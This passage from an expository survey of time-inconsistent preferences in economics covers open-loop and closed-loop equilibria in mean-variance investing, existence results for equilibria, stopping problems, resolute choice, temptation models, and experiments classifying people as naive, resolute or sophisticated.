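| No stock at all | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Open-loop equilibrium | 1.80 | 0.81 | 0.99 |

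The open-loop equilibrium is slightly worse for the first self than never buying any stock. It is an equilibrium all the same, because no self can improve matters by holding less stock for a moment while its successors carry on as planned. (The committed plan scores well partly because the model allows wealth to fall below zero.)

The closed-loop equilibrium has its own peculiarity over long horizons. In discrete time, he found that the amount in risky assets shrinks towards zero as the final date gets further away, and that the closed-loop strategy tends to a negative limit that depends on the Sharpe ratio. In the example above, if the bank pays 2 percent interest and the stock returns 8 percentage points more, the closed-loop investor sells the stock short when more than about 34 years remain, while the open-loop investor never sells it short.

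A short position here means that the present self would rather be poorer, because it expects later selves to take too much risk with any extra money. He calls this the mean-variance puzzle and attributes it to the variance term, which penalises changes in wealth quadratically while the expected value rises only linearly. The thesis removes the puzzle by letting the investor's attitude to risk change with the time that remains, in a way modelled on present bias. The problem therefore seems to lie in the preferences, although they lead only the closed-loop investor to such an extreme position.

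### Dollars or shares

So far, the open-loop investor has chosen a dollar amount. He and Zhou note that if the investor chooses a share of wealth instead, the open-loop equilibrium follows the same path as the closed-loop equilibrium of Björk, Murgoci and Zhou.

The reason is the same as for consumption in fixed fractions. A closed-loop equilibrium is also an open-loop one if its actions do not depend on the state, and here the closed-loop share is the same at every level of wealth. If a deviation produces an extra dollar with ten years left, 32 cents of it go into the stock in both the open-loop and the closed-loop equilibrium. If the dollar amounts later invested in the stock were held fixed instead of the shares, the whole extra dollar would stay in the bank.

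The same rule explains why the two equilibria give the same dollar amounts when the weight on expected wealth is a fixed number m. The closed-loop investor then holds the same number of dollars at every level of wealth, so later selves would not respond to a deviation even if they could. If the choice is instead stated as a share of wealth, the equilibria differ, because the same dollar amount is a different share at each level of wealth.

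A closed-loop equilibrium is still the same in either unit, since dividing a rule for dollar amounts by wealth does not change what any self does. (Wealth has to stay positive for the share to make sense, as it does when the investor holds a fixed share at each date.)

The open-loop equilibrium depends on whether the investor chooses a dollar amount or a share of wealth, and Hu and colleagues prove uniqueness only for dollar amounts. When the investor chooses a share, the control multiplies the state, so the problem is no longer linear-quadratic and their theorem does not apply. Two investors with the same preferences and the same market can therefore both be in open-loop equilibrium, one with 32 percent in stock and the other with 56 percent, if one chooses a share and the other a dollar amount.

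### Weighing the two approaches

The investment example supports He and Zhou's preference for closed-loop policies. An investor can see her own wealth and will probably respond to it, and a modeller cannot tell from the market whether she thinks in dollars or in shares.

The strongest open-loop results are the uniqueness theorems. In 2019 Hamaguchi knew of no positive uniqueness result for closed-loop equilibria, but He and Zhou list several, starting in 2012. Cai, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *On the Time-Inconsistent Deterministic Linear-Quadratic Control*, added one for linear-quadratic problems without random shocks, in which the inconsistency comes from discounting. They show that such a problem has exactly one linear closed-loop equilibrium if the weights change smoothly with the date, every self puts positive weights on controls, and no self puts negative weights on states.

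Cai and colleagues' proof avoids the spike method and leads to a single symmetric Riccati equation instead of a separate one for each self. Their assumptions cover the earlier example in which the self at date t gives the squared final state a weight of t, so the only linear equilibrium in that example is the closed-loop solution that starts with an effort of 0.16. Unlike Hu and colleagues' result, theirs does not rule out nonlinear equilibria.

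Open-loop methods have a clearer advantage when the market itself changes at random. The extended Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman system describes the future by the date and the current state, so it cannot handle a Sharpe ratio that depends on the whole past in an arbitrary way. Backward stochastic equations can. If the weight on expected wealth is fixed and the interest rate is zero, the equilibrium of Hu and colleagues is

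u(t) = m·S(t) − γ(t),

where γ comes from a backward equation and is zero when the path of S is known in advance. The second term is a hedge. If S is positive and tends to rise when the stock falls, γ is negative and the investor holds more stock, because losses then come with better prospects. This advantage may not last: He and Zhou report that two groups defined closed-loop equilibria for rules that depend on the whole past in 2020.

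The spike method also requires less smoothness. The standard condition for a closed-loop equilibrium applies only if the rule's expected results vary smoothly with the state, so it cannot show whether rougher equilibria exist. An open-loop control does not have to be a function of the state.

A rule is a closed-loop equilibrium exactly when zero departure from it is an open-loop equilibrium, so the spike method can in principle be used for closed-loop equilibria too. But the rule then becomes part of the state equation, which the method requires to be twice differentiable. He and Zhou point out that the rule must therefore be twice differentiable, and they see no advantage over the usual approach.

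## When closed-loop equilibria exist and are unique in continuous time

As in discrete time, a closed-loop equilibrium is a fixed point. A guessed rule, û, determines the continuation value each self can expect from every state. These values determine the best actions, which make up a new rule, T(û). An equilibrium exists exactly when T(û) = û for some rule û.

He and Zhou explain why this is difficult. T is highly nonlinear, so a change in the guess can affect the best actions in complicated ways. The extended HJB system also requires the rule's expected results to vary smoothly with the state, and the new rule may not be smooth even if the guess was. Most papers therefore guess a formula for a particular problem and check that it is an equilibrium.

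Without random shocks, general results are very limited. Ekeland and Lazrak report a theorem by Ekeland and Louis Nirenberg that applies when utility, production and the discount function are all analytic, meaning that each equals a power series near every point. A solution then exists, but only for a short time before the final date and near a given level of capital. When a guessed rule is updated, the new rule depends on the slope of the value function, so each round uses up one derivative. A function with only a few derivatives would soon have none left, but an analytic function has infinitely many.

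### How random shocks help

Suppose a self chooses the drift a of a state x, while shocks of fixed size σ also move x. The self chooses a to maximize the immediate reward plus a times the slope of the continuation value. The curvature of the continuation value doesn't affect this choice, because a doesn't change the size of the shocks.

Shocks also smooth the value function. If a payoff arrives after h years and lies between −M and M, depending on the state, its expected value today has a slope of at most 0.8M/(σ√h), even if the payoff itself jumps from one state to the next.

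This limits how much a change in the guess can matter. Suppose that changing the guessed slopes by at most d changes the flow of rewards by at most L·d, where L is a constant. With h years left, the new slopes then change by at most roughly 1.6·L·d·√h/σ. If h is small enough, this is less than half of d, so repeated guesses converge to a single rule. Repeating the argument for each earlier period, back to the start, gives existence and uniqueness.

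The argument assumes that shocks disturb the state in every direction (are non-degenerate) and that actions do not affect the size of the shocks. The first assumption is needed because the bound on the slope becomes useless as σ approaches zero. Without the second, the best action would also depend on the curvature. The bound on curvature grows like 1/h as h shrinks, instead of 1/√h, so the effects of a changed guess would no longer add up to a finite amount.

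Yong's 2012 theorem relies on both assumptions. *Time-Inconsistent Recursive Stochastic Optimal Control Problems*, by Qingmeng Wei, Yong and Zhiyong Yu, allows more general objectives but keeps both. Both papers prove existence and uniqueness.

Hernández and Possamaï, in *Me, myself and I* (2020), let rules and payoffs depend on the whole past. They assume that the drift lies in the range of the volatility matrix, rather than requiring shocks in every direction. An action can then push the state only in directions in which shocks also push it. Changing the action changes how likely paths are but does not make new paths possible, so one can compare all rules on the same set of paths. *Me, myself and I* also proves that an equilibrium exists and is unique when actions do not affect the size of the shocks.

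Like the convergence theorem for short periods, these results do not cover standard portfolio choice. Economists have found equilibria for many such problems by guessing a formula. The assumption of non-degenerate shocks has also been hard to remove. *A Time-Inconsistent Stochastic Optimal Control Problem in an Infinite Time Horizon* (2025) constructs an equilibrium for a problem without a final date, and describes the case of degenerate shocks as wide open. It also leaves open whether its equilibrium HJB equation is well-posed over the whole horizon.

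### Weak, regular and strong equilibrium

All these results use the short-interval test. A plan can pass this test even if the self would gain ε² by deviating for a time ε, however short.

Huang and Zhou (2019), in *Strong and Weak Equilibria for Time-Inconsistent Stochastic Control in Continuous Time*, therefore call a plan that passes the short-interval test a weak equilibrium. In a strong equilibrium, each alternative must bring no gain once the interval is short enough, and how short may depend on the alternative.

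The logarithmic consumption example, with 100 units and ten years left, shows how demanding this is. A committed agent and a sophisticated one start consuming at the same rate. But in equilibrium the rate initially falls at 38 percent a year, whereas the present self would like it to fall at 100 percent a year.

A self that controls its consumption for a time ε can therefore start at the equilibrium rate and then reduce consumption faster than the equilibrium plan does. This raises the value of its plan by about 0.02 if ε is a year and by about 0.00003 if ε is a month. For short intervals the gain is roughly 0.064ε³. The gain divided by ε tends to zero as ε does, but the gain itself is positive for every ε, so the plan is a weak equilibrium but not a strong one.

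Xue Dong He and Zhaoli Jiang proved in 2019 that three standard problems have no strong equilibrium: consumption and investment with non-exponential discounting, mean-variance investment, and a version of mean-variance investment in which the investor's attitude to risk depends on wealth.

They proposed an intermediate concept, regular equilibrium, which exists in all three problems. It applies the strong test only to alternatives that start with a different action from the one the plan prescribes. The consumption plan passes because starting at any other fixed rate causes a loss proportional to ε, which outweighs any gain from slowing down faster. A weak equilibrium is regular if the prescribed action is the only best action in the short-interval test.

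### Strong equilibria with finitely many states

Huang and Zhou obtain a general existence result for strong equilibria in a simpler setting, where the state jumps between finitely many values at random times and the person controls the rate of each jump. A weak equilibrium exists if the set of available jump rates is closed, bounded and convex and the immediate payoff is concave in those rates. A strong equilibrium exists if the payoff is also strictly concave and changes smoothly enough with delay.

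When the payoff is concave, the best replies to any guess form a convex set, so Huang and Zhou can apply a fixed-point theorem for set-valued maps. Strict concavity leaves only one best reply, so any other choice gives a lower payoff. He and Zhou point out that the selves in this model can only use rules that do not change over time. The selves therefore cannot make a deviation like the one in the consumption example, which starts at the equilibrium rate and then changes.

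The set of jump rates has to be bounded. Suppose one state gives a payoff of 0 and another gives 1, and the person can leave the worse state at any finite rate without penalty. A higher rate is always better, so there is no equilibrium. The same is true under exponential discounting.

Huang and Zhou also construct a problem with two equilibria, only one of which is strong. A machine is either working or broken. While it is broken, the owner chooses a repair rate a at a cost of a². While it is working, the owner chooses how intensively to use it, b, which is also the rate at which it breaks down. The payoff from a working machine is 193/144 + 5b/6 if b is below 7/12, and 2 − (1 − b)² otherwise. The weight on a payoff t periods ahead is the average of exp(−t) and exp(−2t).

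| | Repair rate a | Intensity of use b | Value when working | Value when broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak but not strong | 0.417 | 0.583 | 0.981 | 0.148 |
| Strong | 0.424 | 0 | 1.005 | 0.158 |

In the weak equilibrium, a working machine is worth 5/6 more than a broken one. The gain in current payoff from using it a little harder therefore equals the loss from extra breakdowns, and any b up to 7/12 passes the short-interval test. But the owner gains about 0.024ε² by resting the machine for a short time ε, and so prefers to deviate. In the strong equilibrium, the owner always keeps b at zero, and every self is better off than in the weak one.

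Dividing time into short periods does not rule out equilibria that are weak but not strong. Huang and Zhou prove that, under a continuity condition, equilibria of the discrete-time game converge to a weak equilibrium as the periods shrink. In one of their examples, the limit is not strong, so some self would deviate from it even though no self would deviate from the discrete-time equilibria that converge to it.

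### A stopping problem without an equilibrium

In a stopping problem, each self can only stop or wait. Suppose a business loses X a year, and its owner can close it at any time for a one-off cost of 100. The losses fluctuate at random with no trend and a volatility of 20 percent. The owner weights a cost s years ahead by the average of exp(−0.04s) and exp(−0.6s).

A natural rule is to close the business once X reaches some threshold. Smooth pasting, the standard way to find the threshold, requires the expected cost of following the rule to meet the closing cost of 100 without a kink. Here the resulting threshold is 24.

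This rule is not an equilibrium. The owner initially discounts at 32 percent a year, the average of 4 and 60 percent, so putting off a payment of 100 saves 32 a year. If X is 28, waiting a little longer costs only 28 a year, so the owner would rather wait than close.

The threshold must therefore be at least 32. But then a self whose yearly loss is just below the threshold would rather close at once. If the threshold is 32, an owner losing 31 a year expects waiting to cost about 104 in total, while closing now costs 100. Higher thresholds fail in the same way, so no threshold gives an equilibrium. This problem would not arise with a single exponential discount rate, because the smooth-pasting threshold would always be above the yearly saving from delay.

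In a general result published in 2021, Ken Seng Tan, Wei Wei and Xun Yu Zhou derived an inequality that determines whether smooth pasting produces an equilibrium in their stopping problem. They showed that even very simple non-exponential discount functions can violate this inequality. When smooth pasting fails, their problem has no equilibrium stopping rule.

Randomisation can make an equilibrium possible. In one equilibrium of the example, the owner waits while X is below 18, closes at a random time while X is between 18 and 32, and closes at once if X is above 32. The owner must also be especially likely to close when X is exactly 18. Between 18 and 32, every self is indifferent between closing and waiting.

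### Problems with many equilibria

Ekeland and Lazrak apply their theory to economic growth. A country produces f(k) from its capital k and divides the output between consumption and investment. With exponential discounting, capital settles at the level where its return, f′(k), equals the discount rate. With other discount functions, they find only that the return must lie in a certain interval.

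The interval arises because a self's reason to save depends on how quickly it expects its successors to consume the extra capital. Suppose that extra capital near the resting level shrinks at a rate q. If self t saves one more unit, consumption rises at first by f′(k) + q, and this increase then fades at rate q. In equilibrium the unit must be worth as much to the self saved as consumed, so

f′(k) = 1 / [∫ h(s) · exp(−qs) ds] − q,

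where h is the discount function and the integral runs over all future delays.

If h is the average of exponential functions with rates of 2 and 10 percent, the return can lie anywhere between 3.3 and 6 percent. When q is very small, successors spread the extra consumption over a long time, so the low discount rate at long delays matters most and the return is close to 3.3 percent. If q is 10 percent a year, the return is 5 percent. When q is very large, successors consume the extra capital almost at once, so the return is close to the initial discount rate of 6 percent. As in Krusell and Smith's model, the interval shrinks to a point as discounting approaches the exponential form.

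The investor who maximises median final wealth also has many equilibria. He and Zhou describe a set of them that start from the same initial wealth, and a simple version shows where they come from. Let the interest rate be zero and the stock again return 8 percent more than the bank, with a volatility of 20 percent. Suppose later selves will never let wealth fall below some floor, and will always hold stock worth twice the excess of wealth over the floor. The present self's median outcome is then highest if it follows the same rule. Holding more stock for a moment would raise the average excess but lower the median excess.

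This is true for any floor below initial wealth. Someone with 100 dollars and a ten-year horizon could hold 200 dollars of stock with a floor of zero, or 40 dollars with a floor of 80. Median final wealth is about 223 dollars under the first plan and 125 under the second. The first self prefers the lower floor, but it cannot change its successors' floor by deviating alone. A plan with a floor of 80 is not an equilibrium for someone who starts with 50 dollars, so these plans are equilibria only from some levels of wealth.

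### A vanishing reward for randomising

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium under Time-Inconsistency*, prove existence without first requiring a smooth solution of the equilibrium HJB equation. Like Cao and Wang in discrete time, they give each self an entropy bonus and then let it shrink to zero. The main assumptions are:

- The horizon is infinite, and the inconsistency comes from how rewards depend on their distance from the present.
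- Actions affect only the drift of the state, and shocks disturb the state in every direction.
- Each self chooses from a closed and bounded set of actions with no infinitely thin parts.
- Rewards are bounded and fade fast enough to have a finite total, and both rewards and drift change gradually with the action.

When the bonus has weight λ, the best reply again has a probability density proportional to exp(H(a)/λ), where H(a) is the immediate reward of action a plus the drift it causes times the slope of the continuation value. A guess about the slope therefore gives a policy, and the value of that policy gives a new slope.

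The proof must keep these slopes bounded. Wang and colleagues show that if the guessed slopes are at most y, the new ones are at most A·[1 + ln(1 + y)] for some constant A. Because the logarithm grows so slowly, there is some bound for which guesses within it lead to new slopes that are also within it. If A is 10, for example, guesses of up to 50 lead to new slopes of at most 49.3. Schauder's fixed-point theorem, which applies to continuous maps from a compact convex set into itself, then gives an equilibrium for each small positive λ, but it does not show that the equilibrium is unique.

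For small λ, the bound on the slopes does not depend on λ, so some sequence of these equilibria has values and slopes that converge as λ shrinks to zero. The curvature and the policies converge only in an average sense, so the limit satisfies the equilibrium HJB equation at almost every point, but perhaps not everywhere. Because of the shocks, the state spends no time at the exceptional points, and Wang and colleagues can still prove that the limiting policy is an equilibrium of the original problem. It passes the weak test, but they do not show that it passes the strong one.

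The limiting policy may be randomised. Suppose a self chooses an effort between 0 and 1. If each unit of effort adds 0.1 to H, average effort is 0.90 when λ is 0.01 and 0.99 when λ is 0.001, so the limit is full effort with certainty. But the amount each unit adds depends on later selves' policies, and it may shrink along with λ. If each unit always adds 2λ, average effort stays at 0.66 however small λ becomes, and the limiting policy mixes high and low effort.

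Randomising in this model adds no noise to the state, which drifts at the average rate for the mixture of actions. If each self has a single best action in almost every state, the limiting policy does not randomise. This holds, for example, when the actions form an interval, the drift is linear in the action and the reward is strictly concave. Wang and colleagues leave for later work the case where actions also affect the size of the shocks.

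### Several people and lump-sum actions

Possamaï and Rossato study several people who affect one another and all have mean-variance preferences. In equilibrium, no person gains by changing strategy while the others keep theirs, and no self gains by departing from its own person's plan. With N people, finding such an equilibrium is equivalent to solving a system of 3N backward stochastic differential equations.

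This soon becomes impractical, so Possamaï and Rossato also study a very large population of similar people, where no individual noticeably affects the whole and three equations are enough. They prove that the equilibria for N people converge to the large-population equilibrium as N grows, provided that it is unique.

Other recent work adds actions that can change the state abruptly, such as paying out a lump sum. Jia, Liang and Luo (2026), in *Equilibria for Time-inconsistent Regular-singular Control Problems with Non-exponential Discount*, consider a firm that continuously adjusts its effort and can also pay dividends of any size. In their standard equilibrium, no self gains by changing both effort and dividends for a short time. In a "mild" equilibrium, no self gains by changing only one of them. They construct a mild equilibrium that is not standard, so a firm that gains nothing from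 changing either decision alone may still gain from changing both.

For two kinds of non-exponential discounting, Jia and colleagues find standard equilibria with simple thresholds. If the cost of dividends is relatively low, the firm makes the greatest possible effort when its surplus is below one threshold and pays dividends when the surplus is above another. If the cost is relatively high, the firm still pays dividends above a threshold but makes no effort, even when it is close to bankruptcy.

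## Whether one person should be modelled as a game

The game between selves assumes that each self follows its own preferences and cannot bind later selves. But many people keep resolutions, and a person who changes their mind may still be better described as one agent than as several. It is also unclear how many people with conflicting selves foresee the conflict.

### Keeping a resolution

Lotito's *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice* discusses an example that Peter Hammond published in 1976. A man is considering an addictive drug. He would most like to take it for a while and stop before it harms him. His second choice is never to start, and his last is to become an addict. But once he has started, he will prefer to go on. A naive man starts and becomes an addict, while a sophisticated one never starts.

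The philosopher Edward McClennen described a third possibility, resolute choice, in 1990. The resolute man starts, and then stops as planned even though he would now rather continue. In McClennen's words, he treats his first evaluation "as dispositive of evaluation in the future". He gets what a committed agent would get, without any outside device to bind him.

Koboldt (1996) makes a related objection in *Consistent planning, backwards induction, and rule-governed behavior*. Even people capable of consistent planning may be unwilling to do it, because the assumptions it requires make it unattractive as advice. Koboldt suggests that committing to rules may be a more natural way to handle a sequence of choices.

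Both proposals face a difficulty because a person needs a reason to keep a resolution when the time comes. Once the man has started taking the drug, he prefers to continue, and his earlier decision does not change his options. If he stops because he dislikes breaking his word, that dislike is part of his later preferences, and all things considered he no longer prefers to continue. The game between selves then also predicts that he will stop.

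He might also stop because he expects one lapse to lead to others, as in the saving equilibria that depend on threats. No self in such an equilibrium acts against its own preferences. But this explanation requires later selves who can respond, and Hammond's example has only one later decision.

### A cost of paying attention

In *Modeling internal commitment mechanisms and self-control*, Benhabib and Bisin (2005) propose a mechanism for keeping resolutions. They object that economists who consider only Markov equilibria between selves assume, in effect, that people have no self-control. They argue that the evidence for present bias does not justify this assumption, because psychologists designed many of the experiments to reveal spontaneous preferences and to avoid situations that call for self-control.

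In their simplest model, a person plans to divide wealth w between two periods and to consume c* in the first. When that period arrives, an automatic impulse pushes the person to consume a different amount, c′. Sticking to the plan requires attention, at a cost of b. With δ as the ordinary discount factor, the person sticks to the plan if

[U(c*) + δ · U(w − c*)] − [U(c′) + δ · U(w − c′)] > b.

The left side is the loss from giving in, measured by the preferences the person had when making the plan. Suppose utility is logarithmic, w is 100, δ is 1 and b is 0.1. The plan is to consume 50 in each period. An impulse to consume 60 would cause a loss of 0.04, so the person gives in. An impulse to consume 80 would cause a loss of 0.45, so the person resists. The threshold is about 65.

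Benhabib and Bisin extend this rule to saving over many periods. When temptations are larger, people exercise self-control more often but set less ambitious saving goals. People distracted by other tasks exercise self-control less often and also set less ambitious goals. A simple goal, such as saving a constant share of wealth, can be better than one that varies with the rate of return, because it is easier to keep in mind.

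Benhabib and Bisin cite studies of windfalls as evidence for the model. People's consumption responds to windfalls more than the standard theory of saving predicts, but the excess is much smaller when the windfall is large. This fits a person who resists only costly impulses. The evidence for the underlying brain process was weaker. It came from experiments with other tasks, such as naming the ink color of a word that spells a different color, and Benhabib and Bisin noted that nobody had used brain imaging to test the process on saving decisions.

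The model gives a reason for keeping a resolution, but does so by assuming that a commitment device is always available at a price of b. If b is zero, the person behaves like a committed agent, and if b is very large, the person always gives in. A game between selves can include such a device among each self's actions. The disagreement is therefore mainly about what the selves can do, which is an empirical question.

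### When every self would prefer another plan

Resolutions would be especially valuable where the equilibrium is bad for every self. In the film example, the sophisticated agent sees the worst film in the first week. If the agent kept the coupon until the fourth week, self 1 would get 6.5 instead of 3, and the other selves would get 6.5, 6.5 and 13 instead of nothing.

Kodritsch (2013), in *Essays on Bargaining Theory and Welfare when Preferences are Time-Inconsistent*, asks when this cannot happen. A path is Pareto-optimal if no other path makes at least one self better off and none worse off. Kodritsch uses Hammond's condition of essential consistency. Suppose the present self can choose A or leave a later self to choose between B and C, and the later self would choose B. If the present self prefers A to B, essential consistency requires it to prefer A to C too.

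The film example violates this condition. Self 1 prefers the first film to the second, and self 2 would choose the second over the third. But self 1 prefers the third film to the first.

Kodritsch proves that the only Strotz–Pollak outcome is Pareto-optimal if the number of periods is finite, no self is ever indifferent between two paths, and preferences are essentially consistent. Reaching any other path would require some self to be the first to act differently. Essential consistency ensures that this self prefers the equilibrium path, so the other path cannot be better for everyone.

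Preferences can be essentially consistent without being time-consistent. In one of Kodritsch's examples, a person with β = 1/2 has to do a task in one of three periods. Doing it in either of the first two periods costs 2 immediately and brings a reward of 3 later. In the last period, the cost and the reward are both 1.

| | Task in period 1 | Task in period 2 | Task in period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
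| Value to self 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Value to self 2 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0 |

Self 1 wants self 2 to do the task, but self 2 prefers to wait until period 3. Self 1 foresees this and also waits, since 0 is better than −0.5. The selves disagree, but neither of the other paths is better for both.

A naive person would also do this task in period 3. Hammond had shown that under essential consistency, naive and sophisticated people make the same choices in any finite problem without indifference. The theorem therefore guarantees a Pareto-optimal outcome only where foresight does not change behavior. It also does not cover selves who choose amounts, such as the child with a three-day chore, because indifference is hard to avoid in those problems.

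Essential consistency is sufficient but not always necessary. If the first film were worth 7 instead of 3, self 1 would go at once and get its favorite outcome. No other path could then be better for every self, even though the later selves would disagree as much as before.

### When the better plan is also an equilibrium

Kodritsch's other main result concerns problems in which earlier choices affect neither what later selves can do nor how they rank their options. Saving is such a problem if each self chooses what share of its wealth to save and utility is logarithmic or a power function. Suppose the selves are better off on some path than on an equilibrium path, and no self following the better path would want to switch to the rest of the equilibrium path. Then the better path is also an equilibrium, because later selves can respond to any deviation by returning to the old equilibrium.

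This explains why, in the saving example, the threat of going back to consuming 7.0 percent of wealth could sustain the lower share of 5.1 percent. But in the film example, using the coupon leaves later selves with nothing to choose, so no threat can improve on the only equilibrium, which is bad for every self.

The requirement that no self would want to switch back is also needed. In another of Kodritsch's examples, two selves each choose 0 or 1. Self 1 wants the two choices to match. Self 2 gains from choosing 0 itself, but gains more if self 1 chooses 1. The only equilibrium is for both to choose 0. If both chose 1, self 2 would be better off and self 1 no worse off, but self 2 would always switch to 0.

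An equilibrium that is bad for every self is not in itself evidence against the model, since the same thing happens in the prisoner's dilemma. If the better plan is not an equilibrium, the model predicts that the person will look for a commitment device. If the better plan is also an equilibrium, the objection is stronger, because a person who can plan has little reason to settle for the worse of two credible plans. Refinements such as reconsideration-proofness address this objection.

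### Whose preferences measure welfare

Comparing outcomes across all the selves often doesn't show which choice is better. Gul and Pesendorfer describe a consumer who chooses between two assets in period 0. The illiquid asset commits her to low consumption in period 1 and high consumption in period 2. With the liquid asset, she would spend heavily in period 1. Buying the illiquid asset benefits her period-0 self but harms her period-1 self, so the purchase is neither better nor worse for her selves as a group.

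It is hard to say why the first self should decide, as it does for a committed agent, just because its preferences came first. Hey and Panaccione (2009), in *Myopic, Naive, Resolute or Sophisticated?*, conclude that there seems to be no right answer about which preferences are the true ones.

Some of these comparisons also cannot be inferred from choices. Saying that self 2 would be better off if self 1 had not used the film coupon means comparing two pasts, and self 2 can never choose between them. Kodritsch points out that no choice experiment could measure such preferences, even if it offered full commitment. The modeller adds them, as assumptions about welfare, to the preferences that explain behavior.

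### One person who faces temptation

Gul and Pesendorfer avoid the problem by describing the consumer as a single person whose preferences never change. In every period, her first choice is to own the illiquid asset and consume little in period 1. Her second choice is to own the liquid asset and spend heavily. Her last choice is to own the liquid asset and consume little, because resisting the temptation to spend would be too unpleasant.

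This ranking leads to the same choices as the game. She buys the illiquid asset, and she would spend if she had the liquid one. But under the ranking, the purchase makes her better off in every period. To find out whether a policy helps her, we only need to ask whether she would vote for it when the government introduces it.

The two descriptions differ on whether the consumer in period 1 is glad that her money is locked away. Her choices cannot show which is right, because by then she can no longer choose between the assets. The simpler account of welfare therefore depends on how we interpret her behavior.

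Other choices can distinguish the game from costly temptation. Suppose a person who wants to eat well assigns a value of 10 to a restaurant that serves only salad and 4 to one that serves only cake. If resisting cake lowers her value by 3, a restaurant that serves both is worth 10 − 3 = 7, and she orders salad there. In the game between selves, the restaurant that serves both would be worth 10 if she expected to order salad and 4 if she expected to order cake, but never 7. Someone who pays to avoid a temptation that she would have resisted therefore does not fit Strotz's model.

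If resisting cake lowers her utility by 300, she would order cake, and both models assign a value of 4 to the restaurant that serves both dishes. Gul and Pesendorfer's approximation theorem implies that any finite set of choices that fits Strotz's model also fits some model in which resisting temptation lowers utility. Such data can be evidence against the game, but they cannot rule out temptation in favor of it.

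Choices between sets of options can also reveal what a person expects to do. If she prefers the salad restaurant to the one that serves both dishes, and thinks the one that serves both is no better than the cake restaurant, she evidently expects to order cake. One can test whether such expectations are correct by removing the options she does not later choose and checking whether her valuation changes. A sophisticated person's valuation stays the same. A naive person values the restaurant with both dishes at 10 because she expects to order salad, but she then orders cake. If the restaurant stopped serving salad, her valuation would fall to 4.

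### How sophistication became the standard assumption

Such tests matter because most economists who apply the game assume sophistication. Tyson traces the habit to a 1997 paper on illiquid assets in which Laibson called it "standard practice" to model a consumer as a sequence of selves in a game. Laibson cited three papers, by Pollak, by Peleg and Yaari, and by Goldman, who were all correcting Strotz's theory of the sophisticated agent and did not ask whether real savers are sophisticated. In Tyson's view, the assumption became standard practice "simply by being described as such".

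Tyson does not argue that everyone is naive, and expects a realistic account to combine the two.

### Experiments on naive, resolute and sophisticated choice

Hey and Lotito's *Naïve, Resolute or Sophisticated?* (2007; journal version 2009) reports what they believed was the first experiment to sort people into these types. The inconsistency in their experiment comes from attitudes to risk. Many people prefer £30 for certain to an 80 percent chance of £50. But many of them prefer to aim for the £50 if there is first a 75 percent chance of getting nothing, which leaves a choice between a 25 percent chance of £30 and a 20 percent chance of £50.

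Suppose a person with these preferences can take a first offer, which pays £31 with a probability of 25 percent and £1 otherwise. Or they can enter a lottery that has a 25 percent chance of taking them to a second choice, between £30 for certain and an 80 percent chance of £50. If they like a 20 percent chance of £50 better than the first offer, the types behave as follows:

- A naive person enters the lottery, planning to aim for the £50, but takes the £30 if the second choice arrives. The first offer would have paid £1 more whatever happened.
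- A sophisticated person foresees this and takes the first offer.
- A resolute person enters the lottery and aims for the £50 as planned.

Fifty students at the University of York faced twelve decision problems, with prizes of up to £150, and bid for the right to play each one. The bids helped show what the students expected, since a naive person values a problem by the plan they intend to follow and a sophisticated person by the choice they will actually make. Hey and Lotito worked out which type best fitted each student's 24 decisions and bids, allowing for random errors.

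Hey and Panaccione used a simpler task with 71 participants in Rome. Each participant divided €40 between two options. One option was then chosen at random, and the participant divided the money placed there between two further options, one of which was again chosen at random. Participants knew all the probabilities, faced 27 such problems, and received their winnings from one of the problems. Hey and Panaccione added a myopic type, who makes the first decision as if there were no second.

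The table shows what each type would do in one of the problems, for one set of preferences. Left has a 60 percent chance of coming up in the first stage and, if it does, a 70 percent chance in the second.

| Type | Placed on left at first | Placed on left in the second stage |
|---|---|---|
| Myopic | €20.00 | €11.04 |
| Naive | €27.25 | €15.05 |
| Resolute | €27.25 | €20.88 |
| Sophisticated | €21.10 | €11.65 |

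The two experiments gave very different results. People who weight outcomes by their probabilities, as expected utility theory requires, are always consistent here, so the types do not differ for them. The table therefore also gives separate results for participants who clearly departed from that theory.

| Best-fitting type | Hey and Lotito, all 50 | Hey and Lotito, 28 clear departures | Hey and Panaccione, all 71 | Hey and Panaccione, 35 clear departures |
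|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 25 | 15 | 9 | 2 |
| Resolute | 20 | 12 | 39 | 24 |
| Sophisticated | 5 | 1 | 16 | 7 |
| Myopic | not included | not included | 7 | 2 |

Sophisticated people were a minority in both experiments, but the share of naive people fell from half to about an eighth. Many individual classifications are also uncertain. For 35 of the 71 participants in Rome, no type fitted significantly better than all the others. In simulations with one set of preferences, the method misclassified myopic people 30 percent of the time but almost always classified the other types correctly.

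### Foresight and equilibrium play

These experiments show that sophistication describes many people poorly, at least in short and unfamiliar tasks. They are weaker evidence about self-control, because sticking to a plan for a few minutes in a game of chance is probably much easier than giving up cigarettes. The large number of resolute participants surprised the researchers in both cases. Hey and Lotito suggest that students may have used the 15 minutes they had for each set of four problems to work out a strategy and then stuck to it.

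Some resolute participants may have had no change in preference to resist, because a participant whose preferences stayed the same between the stages would act in the same way as one who resisted a change. Neither experiment offered the second-stage choice on its own. The researchers instead inferred what participants would want at that point by applying a formula for attitudes to risk afresh to the remaining probabilities.

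Asking people about their plans would not easily solve the problem. Hey and Lotito point out that people have no incentive to report a plan truthfully unless they must carry it out, and making them carry it out turns the task into one with commitment. The question may also prompt them to make a plan they would not otherwise have made.

Even a participant who is clearly sophisticated tells us little about equilibrium play. With only two decisions, self 2 has no successor, so self 1 only has to predict one choice and respond to it. In longer games, self 1 must also predict what self 2 expects of self 3. The experiments did not test whether people can do this, whether they keep to a plan because they fear later lapses, or which equilibrium they choose when there are several. They also did not include a type who predicts later actions correctly but treats them as fixed when considering a deviation,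 as in an open-loop equilibrium.
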